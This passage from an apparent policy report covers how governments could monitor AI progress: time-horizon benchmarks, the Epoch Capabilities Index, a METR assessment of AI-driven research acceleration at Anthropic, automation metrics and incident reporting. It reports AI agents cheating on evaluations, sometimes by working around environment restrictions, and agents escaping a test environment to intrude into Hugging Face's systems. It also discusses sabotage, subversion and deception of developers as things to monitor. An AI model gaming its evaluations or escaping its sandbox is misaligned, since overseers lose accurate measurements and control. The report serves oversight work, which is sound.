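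The software around the model also affects the result. When METR moved to a different testing system, it ran the original tasks on both the old and new systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty intervals, but the change for Sonnet 4.5 equals almost two months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

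Cheating causes much larger errors. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The difference is a factor of almost 25, or about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. If the danger level were 160 hours, the same test runs would put the model either far below it or well above it, depending on how METR counted cheating.

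In tests of dangerous capabilities, it is unclear whether a run in which the model cheated should count as a success or a failure. A model that exploits a fault in the scoring has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the run as a success overstates its skill. But if it found the fault by working around the restrictions of its environment, counting the run only as a failure hides an ability that matters for security. Monitoring bodies should publish the results counted both ways and record the kind of cheating separately.

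The November report adds longer tasks to the suite, as well as tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

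Reinforcement learning is probably part of the explanation. It works best when a computer can check immediately whether an answer is right, as in coding and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. A program can check the results of all of METR's original tasks, so they measure the kind of work on which models have improved most.

### How quickly a benchmark saturates

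A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it and their scores no longer show which model is better. This can happen quickly, as it did with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

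The first score is from the original 50 problems, and the second is from a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI released in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the test may therefore have caused some of the early failures, but the correction can hardly explain most of the rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

A benchmark is most informative while scores are in the middle of the range. If the odds of solving a Tier 4 problem grew at a constant rate over the 14 months, the best score took about nine months to rise from 10% to 90%. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. At that pace, an agency that starts on a replacement only when scores pass 50% will probably have a gap in its measurements, so it would do better to start when the first model reaches about 10%.

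### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to keep a continuous record is to combine many benchmarks, so that new ones can take over as old ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one capability score and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. It estimates them together, on the assumption that results follow this curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Models do not all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If model A scores 95% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one, and model B scores 60% on the hard one, the index can place B above A even if B was never tested on the easy one.

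The units have no meaning outside the index. On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Epoch AI found that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The ixbt article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. On Anthropic's own version, its models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

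Epoch AI also compared four measures of AI capability and found acceleration in three of them. The evidence that progress has sped up therefore does not depend only on METR's choice of tasks, though the acceleration is not uniform across measures.

The ECI and METR's time horizons largely agree. Among the models METR tested, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Growth of 15 points a year therefore means a doubling every four months. The slower growth before April 2024, about 8 points a year, means a doubling every seven and a half months, close to METR's long-run figure. GPT-6 Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is 214 minutes. If the 50% horizon also doubles every five points, Astra's is about 38 hours, which is consistent with the report of a working week.

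An alert level is easy to calculate on this scale, because a constant number of doublings becomes a constant number of points:

alert level = danger level − yearly growth × years needed for reporting and response

A government would have had to set the alert at about 152, barely above GPT-5's score, to get a year's notice of a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Choosing the danger level is difficult because the index averages over many skills, and no particular score means that a model can attack a power station or help someone make a weapon. An agency could note the scores of the first models to pass a dangerous-capability test, such as GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy and scored 167 on the index. It could then test any other model that scores within a few points of them.

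Combining benchmarks delays saturation but does not prevent it. A benchmark on which every leading model scores 99% is almost useless for ranking them, so the top of the scale depends on the few tests that are still hard. If those are mostly in mathematics and coding, progress there can raise the index without much improvement elsewhere. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

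### Objections to METR's trend

The writer Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human testers are a poor basis for measuring how hard the tasks are. METR accepts much of the criticism of the tasks. It describes them as much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. AI performance dropped substantially when METR had people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

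The human sample may bias estimates of task length in either direction. METR's testers are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the task beforehand. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the software might finish much faster, so a "two-hour" task could take far less than two hours for the person who normally does it. Counting only successful attempts may make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because slower people are more likely to give up and be left out of the average.

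A constant error of this kind changes the level of the trend but not its doubling time. If every task really took a third of the stated time, every horizon would be a third as long but would double just as often. A government interested only in the speed of progress can therefore ignore the error, but an alert level set in hours would be wrong by the same factor as the task times. If models improve fastest on unrealistic tasks, however, the trend also overstates the speed of progress on real work.

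The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success threshold because a worker who failed half the time would not be much use. METR answers that the 80% horizon shows a very similar trend. A much stricter threshold, such as 99%, would be hard to measure because METR would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure should not be taken literally.

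Whether a 50% success rate is too low depends on the purpose. A company that wants to replace an employee needs high reliability. An attacker who can try many targets may be satisfied with far less than 50%, if failed attempts use few resources and do not expose the attack. The 50% horizon therefore makes AI seem closer to taking over ordinary jobs than it is, but may understate how useful AI is to attackers.

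In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes the most detailed objection, using data from inside AI companies. On real work, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and tool failures. Estimates from the ECI and METR's data are 41 times as high as the Google figure and 33 times as high as the OpenAI one. Naam also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

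Some of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam cites estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which probably comes from the messiness of real work, as Naam argues.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that the growth rate depends on the success rate one looks at. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's through the middle of those two ranges gives these rough horizons:

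| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In real work at OpenAI, the length of task that agents can complete with a 50% success rate has apparently grown almost as fast as METR's trend. The length at an 80% success rate has hardly grown, which supports Naam's view. Both estimates are crude because the data cover only two ranges of task length, and the 80% estimate is especially crude because it relies on extending the curve far below two hours. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given the agents different work as the models improved. Still, the table suggests that agents at OpenAI now finish long tasks much more often but have not become much more dependable on short ones.

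Naam's comparison is strong evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will do a researcher's job. It is weaker evidence about cyberattacks, because an attacker, like METR's scoring program, can see at once whether an attempt worked. Models also succeeded every time on Zero Energy, which was a long task. For dangers of this kind, METR's horizons and AISI's cyber ranges are probably better guides. To judge how far AI can do research, a government would need success rates on real tasks, sorted by length, from every frontier developer, with the same definitions each time. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish such rates.

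## How far AI is automating AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI to do parts of the research and development that produces new AI systems. It ranges from an assistant that fixes a researcher's code to a group of AI agents that chooses the question, runs the experiments and interprets the results. A government should track it because, if AI speeds up research, there will be less time between an alert from any other indicator and the arrival of a dangerous capability. OpenAI and Google measure how well AI does their staff's work, which includes research on the next model.

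The effect on alert levels is large. If research becomes k times as fast, the doubling time of AI capability shrinks by the same factor, and:

new alert level = (old alert level)^k, with both as shares of the danger level

The table assumes that capability used to double every four months and that the government needs 12 months to receive a reading and respond.

| Pace of research | Alert level, as a share of the danger level | Time left if the alert stays at 13% |
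|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13% | 12 months |
| 1.3 times as fast | 7% | 9 months |
| Twice as fast | 1.6% | 6 months |
| Three times as fast | 0.2% | 4 months |

An agency should not correct for the same acceleration twice. The latest doubling times for released models already include whatever help AI gave in building them, so the agency should correct only for a speed-up that has happened inside a company but has not yet shown up in public trends.

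### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

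The blog thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The data included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- the history of efficiency gains in training
- training compute in many areas of research
- headcount, and which staff had produced which advances
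- lines of code, proposed code changes and spending on AI agents over time
- staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Some especially sensitive topics were off limits, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information.

METR's main measurement is that Anthropic's progress on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff on the project judged from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

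METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which leaves several other possible causes, such as better ideas or more staff. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

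Most of this help comes from AI assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous work contributed less, although METR saw signs that it would soon matter more. METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop progress in the next 12 months, such as shortages of data or of compute for experiments. It found no evidence of significant ones, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in the result.

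Readers cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

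Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a plausible one for not publishing the full report, but it doesn't apply to confidential disclosure, because a government could read the report without handing it to competitors. According to thezvi, Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A standing right of access would be more useful for monitoring, because a subpoena produces one set of documents and tracking a trend requires many.

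### Why released models showed less

As thezvi points out, the data on public models still fit a story in which capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. A single jump and a lasting acceleration look the same at first, but later models should stay the same distance above the old trend line after a jump and rise further and further above it after an acceleration.

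The later models that could settle this question were internal to Anthropic. The Indian Express describes three unreleased ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes the newer models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, so the internal models mainly strengthened an existing case for acceleration.

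Outside evaluators cannot fill the gap in information about internal models by testing more often. Kinniment and colleagues assess abilities relevant to AI research, but only in public models. A government could fill the gap cheaply by requiring developers to report when each large internal model finished training and how it scored on a fixed set of benchmarks. Companies presumably already run most of these tests for their own use.

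### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR fitted the trend, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the recent growth only makes up for that. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the Anthropic series more reliable.

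The tasks in the index are also easy to check, and models may have improved less on work where success is hard to define, as Naam's figures from inside Google and OpenAI suggest. METR acknowledges this. It also acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the best score on Epoch AI's index rose faster after April 2024 than before, which gives little support to the idea of an industry-wide slow period, so any slow period would have to be specific to Anthropic.

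METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But they had apparently not expected a large effect, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased what they found. thezvi adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Whether the acceleration will continue is a separate question. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was not yet self-sustaining. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research a times as fast, while the next doubling requires b times as much research because the easy improvements are gone. Then:

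time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × b/a

Feedback is self-sustaining only when a is larger than b. If a is 1.5 and b is 2, a doubling that took four months is followed by one that takes more than five, unless the company adds staff or compute. If a is 2.5 and b is still 2, the next doubling takes about three months and the one after that about two and a half. A company can therefore double its pace with AI's help and still see progress level off. METR did not find bottlenecks, which is a reason to take continued acceleration seriously, but this does not show that a is larger than b at Anthropic.

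A government can act before it knows exactly how much AI is speeding up AI research. Even if progress is just 1.3 times as fast as before, an alert threshold that used to give a year's warning now gives about nine months.

### Fourteen metrics

METR's study was a single measurement, but monitoring requires repeating the same measurements over time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for this purpose. Some track how much research AI does or how fast AI is improving. Others track oversight, meaning whether people still understand the research and can control it. Chan and colleagues are especially concerned about the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

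The table gives their ratings for feasibility (how easily a company could collect the data) and sensitivity (how much disclosing the data could harm the company).

| Type | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| | 2. AI compared with people and with mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 3. Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
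| | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| | 5. Gains in compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| | 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
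| | 10. AI's attempts to subvert real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | 11. Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| | 12. How the company divides its compute | Moderate to high | High |
| | 13. Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| | 14. What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

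Several of these metrics are more informative when read together. For example, if AI takes part in more major decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the company needs more oversight than before but may have less of it.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for four of them: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, the division of compute, and the share of spending that goes to compute. Reports on the division of compute would resemble the allocation disclosures that Lifland proposes, but would add a separate figure for the compute that a company's own coding and research agents use. If that figure grows much faster than the compute used to serve customers, the company is probably automating more of its research.

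Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could receive these figures as totals for the whole industry. This would protect secrets but could hide a speed-up at a single company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace and the others did not change, the industry average would rise by only 20%. An agency that wants early warning needs figures for each company, even if it publishes only totals.

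Many of the metrics lag, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because they record automation that has already happened. They can also miss the most important change, when a small increase in the share of automated work allows research to go much faster. If AI did 90% of the work in almost no time and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research could be at most ten times as fast as before. At 95%, the limit would be twenty times, so an increase of five percentage points would double the possible pace.

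### Research tests, working time and spending

Tests of AI's research ability are the main leading indicator among the 14, because a model must be able to do the work before a company can rely on it. Existing tests have models fix software, run machine-learning experiments or reproduce published papers. Companies already publish many results, so an agency can start cheaply with those. Most tests cover software engineering, few cover choosing which idea to try, and none covers months of work with unclear goals and several colleagues. A rising score therefore suggests that automation is getting closer but doesn't measure how close it is. Chan and colleagues cite one experiment on choosing ideas, in which AI predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

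A company could measure automation in practice by tracking how its researchers spend their time. Under Chan and colleagues' proposal, software would sort the activity on each researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI and checking AI's output. A large shift from writing code to instructing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. The records would also show how much time goes into oversight. But the software cannot distinguish careful checking from cursory checking, and it misses work done away from the screen. Staff may also object to the tracking. Publishing only company-wide averages would reduce the privacy problem but not remove it.

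Compute efficiency, measured by how much compute is needed to train a model to a given score, is a more direct indicator of research progress. If AI makes researchers more productive, they should find improvements to training faster, and the compute needed should fall faster too. If it normally falls threefold a year, doubling the pace would make it fall ninefold a year, which is a large enough change to notice even with rough estimates.

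Efficiency gains are hard to attribute because some improvements work much better at larger scale, so a company can appear to have become more inventive when it has only used more compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Measuring efficiency properly may also require training extra models that the company has no other use for. The metric also tracks only the compute needed to reach a given score, not whether the best possible score has risen.

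The cheapest organisational metric comes from the accounts:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

As AI takes over work from people, research spending should shift from salaries to compute. A government can track this with the capital share, which is compute's share of spending on compute and staff. Companies already record both costs for budgets and tax, and the figure reveals little about their methods. But a rise in the share is ambiguous. A company that spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 89%, whether the extra compute runs AI agents that do the work of new researchers or is used for one larger training run. Distinguishing these cases requires data on how the company divides its compute, so a government should collect the two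 metrics together.

Researcher headcount is a limited indicator of automation. A fall would suggest that AI is replacing researchers, but Chan and colleagues expect that human work may become more valuable until AI can do all of it, so a company could automate most of its research and still be hiring.

### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

A company can easily survey its researchers about how many hours a week AI saves them, how much it speeds up each kind of task, or whether it could replace a new junior colleague. Comparing answers across teams can also show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up work on more capable models, which few other metrics can show.

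In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

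The survey figure of 12 times and METR's estimate of about twice the old pace could both be true. If AI made the steps that take up 55% of the time needed to develop a new model 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would take about half as long. The overall effect depends on how much of the process AI speeds up, so a government cannot work it out from the survey figure alone.

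People also misjudge how AI affects their own work, and can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) let experienced software developers use AI for some tasks and not for others. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't measure how useful AI is now.

Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the way the survey presented them, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people calibrate such answers. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review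 of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including this survey, which outsiders could not examine.

METR (2026) still considers surveys useful despite their flaws, because they are cheap and can cover questions that would otherwise be hard to study. In its own survey on AI use, METR asked separately about speed and about the value of the work, because someone can finish many more tasks without producing much more value. Simpler questions probably help too. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work to Claude (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). Even if the delegated work took no time, they could do at most 1.25 times as much.

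An agency that uses surveys should put the same questions to the same people each time and track how their answers change. If they overestimate by a constant factor, the trend is still right. This only partly solves the problem, because people get used to their tools and expect more of them.

### Counting code and AI-led research

The share of code that AI writes is the most widely quoted measure of automation. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite 50% for new code at Google. These figures are easy to collect and show how quickly companies adopted the tools. They will not stay useful for long, because a share of 80% can rise by only 20 more points, however much faster research becomes. They also count every line equally, regardless of its importance.

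The amount of code has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. A simple model shows how one can get such a result. Suppose researchers always divide their time between coding and other work in the same proportions, and that:

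growth in research output = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding)

Eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much research if coding takes half of researchers' time, and twice as much if it takes a third.

An eightfold increase in code is inconsistent with a strict bottleneck. Suppose every piece of research needed fixed amounts of code and other work, and the other work used to take half the time. Even if coding then took no time, researchers could only double their output, so they would need only twice as much code.

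Kwa's conclusion depends on a new line of code being worth as much as an old one. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same thing, the effective increase in code is fourfold and the first estimate falls from 2.8 to 2. Extra code may also go into ideas that lead nowhere. A reader of the forum version of Kwa's note wrote that AI lets their company test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The estimate is for individual researchers, whose experiments still have to wait for chips.

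Anthropic measures the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This measure is closer to what a government wants to know than a count of code, but Anthropic defines "leads" itself and used its own models to rate the work. An outside auditor should have people re-rate a random sample and should keep the definition fixed.

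Two readings are also too few for a forecast. A straight line through them reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-curve, which is more usual for a quantity that cannot exceed 100%, reaches it in October 2026. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of 2027. These dates differ mostly because of the choice of curve.

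A better measure would compare AI with human researchers directly and include the cost. One option is an expenditure horizon, which is like the time horizon but measured in dollars. To estimate it, testers could give AI agents and human researchers the same problem and the same budget, first $1,000, then $10,000, then $100,000. If the agents do better with the two smaller budgets and the people do better with the largest, the horizon lies between $10,000 and $100,000. This measure is relevant to companies deciding whether to spend their next dollar on AI or on staff. It also reflects that developers can spend far more on running their models than outside testers can. The drawback is that testers must also pay expensive researchers to do the work at each new budget level.

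### When acceleration counts as dangerous

Developers' safety policies already include danger levels for research automation, but they define them in ways that are hard to compare. OpenAI's High level applies to a model that helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Google DeepMind has a level for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Of the three, only Anthropic's policy gives outsiders a number to check. As Chan and colleagues quote it, the policy refers to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

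That number became important in August 2026. Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI below twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

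In September, Anthropic again said that it had seen no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's later report does not necessarily conflict with this, because it used data up to the end of October, including data on models that had only just finished training. Ajeya Cotra of METR has since written that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

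METR compared Anthropic's current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is 2018–2024. If progress was slower in those earlier years, as Epoch AI's index suggests for 2023 and early 2024, Anthropic could double the policy's baseline pace before it doubled METR's.

Companies have reasons to understate or overstate the speed-up. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may understate automation because they fear government intervention. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in November, might prefer to look fast. A government should therefore set its own baseline and method, and not wait for a disputed estimate to reach two times. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, about six weeks before METR's report came out. A government with an alert level of 1.5 could have asked for the internal data then.

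## Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a seriously unauthorised action. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Both can reveal an ability that no evaluator has tested for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted this about six weeks before it first classified a model as Critical in cybersecurity, and more than four months before AISI's Zero Energy result became public.

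A government can learn much more from one well-documented case like this than from the number of cases in a year, because that number also depends on how hard people look for them and what they are required to report.

### How reports can double while AI gets safer

The number of reports is the product of four quantities:

reports = amount of use × events per unit of use × share noticed × share of noticed events reported

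The definition of an incident determines what counts as an event in the first place. The table shows an invented example for AI agents.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 10 million | 40 million |
| Events per million tasks | 20 | 8 |
| Events | 200 | 320 |
| Events noticed | 80 (40%) | 160 (50%) |
| Events reported | 40 | 80 |

The number of reports doubles in the second year, although agents cause 60% fewer events per task. Reports per million tasks are a better measure, and they fall from 4 to 2. This 50% fall still understates the improvement, because people notice a larger share of events in the second year.

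Although the rate falls, the number of events rises from 200 to 320, so network defenders have more work. A government needs the total to plan defences and the rate to judge whether models and safeguards are improving.

Incident databases rarely record how much a system is used, a gap known as the missing denominator. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied driverless cars because California requires the companies testing them to report their annual mileage. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents reported in the press was flat while the number per million miles fell. The fall was not statistically significant, but a reader who saw only the counts would not have known that the rate might be falling. Abraham and colleagues warn that, without data on use, people will probably conclude from incident reports that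 AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to mileage is the number of tasks they attempt or the tokens they use. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting denominators from the organisations that run the systems, because public databases do not contain them. A government should ask for separate figures on internal tests. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test, so dividing incidents like it by the number of ChatGPT users would produce a meaningless rate.

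### Databases built from news reports

Two public databases supply most of the figures people quote. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and groups reports about the same event. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor starts from clusters of articles that a news platform has identified as covering one event, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Both are easy to consult, but both depend on what journalists notice and consider worth reporting.

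Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that driverless-car companies must file in California within ten days. The regulator received at least one report every month from January 2019 to February 2025, but the database recorded no incidents in more than half of those months. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Shifting one series to allow for slow publication raised the correlation to just 0.20.

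Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who knew where each company operated could still use press coverage to identify the main turning points, such as Cruise's arrival on Californian roads in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This works for an industry with a few identifiable fleets, but it would be much harder for AI agents, which can act anywhere on the internet.

In the other case, deepfakes, reported incidents surged in 2023, but counts adjusted for media attention and the spread of the tools showed the change in March 2022, about a year earlier. This was found only in hindsight, and the measure of spread was crude, since it relied on how many users of the software site GitHub had bookmarked eight popular tools.

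The databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have a huge number of users and get a lot of press attention, so the incident counts do not rank how dangerous their products are.

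Nobody has settled what counts as one event, either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved question, along with whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The attacker in the Hugging Face case took more than 17,000 actions, which most people would call one incident. But OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unintended actions by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An agency could record that as one failure of control or as more than 100 incidents, and its annual total would depend mostly on this choice.

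### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reports can include events that journalists never hear about, but legal definitions leave out most near misses.

| Source | How it learns of events | Are near misses included? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News and public submissions | Yes | None |
| OECD monitor | News | Not in its definition of an incident | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
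| EU AI Act | Providers of AI systems | No | 2, 10 or 15 days for high-risk systems, depending on the harm |

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident, so adding the two states' reports together could count the same events twice. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control of a model or from access to its stolen parameters. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

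California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) says the same intrusion was reportable in the EU but warns that future ones may not be. Comparing the number of incidents reported in California and the EU would therefore reveal more about their laws than about AI in either place.

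California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records law. The office publishes only an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal models, normally every three months. The office can therefore follow developments during the year, but other governments that rely on the annual summary may learn of an event almost a year late.

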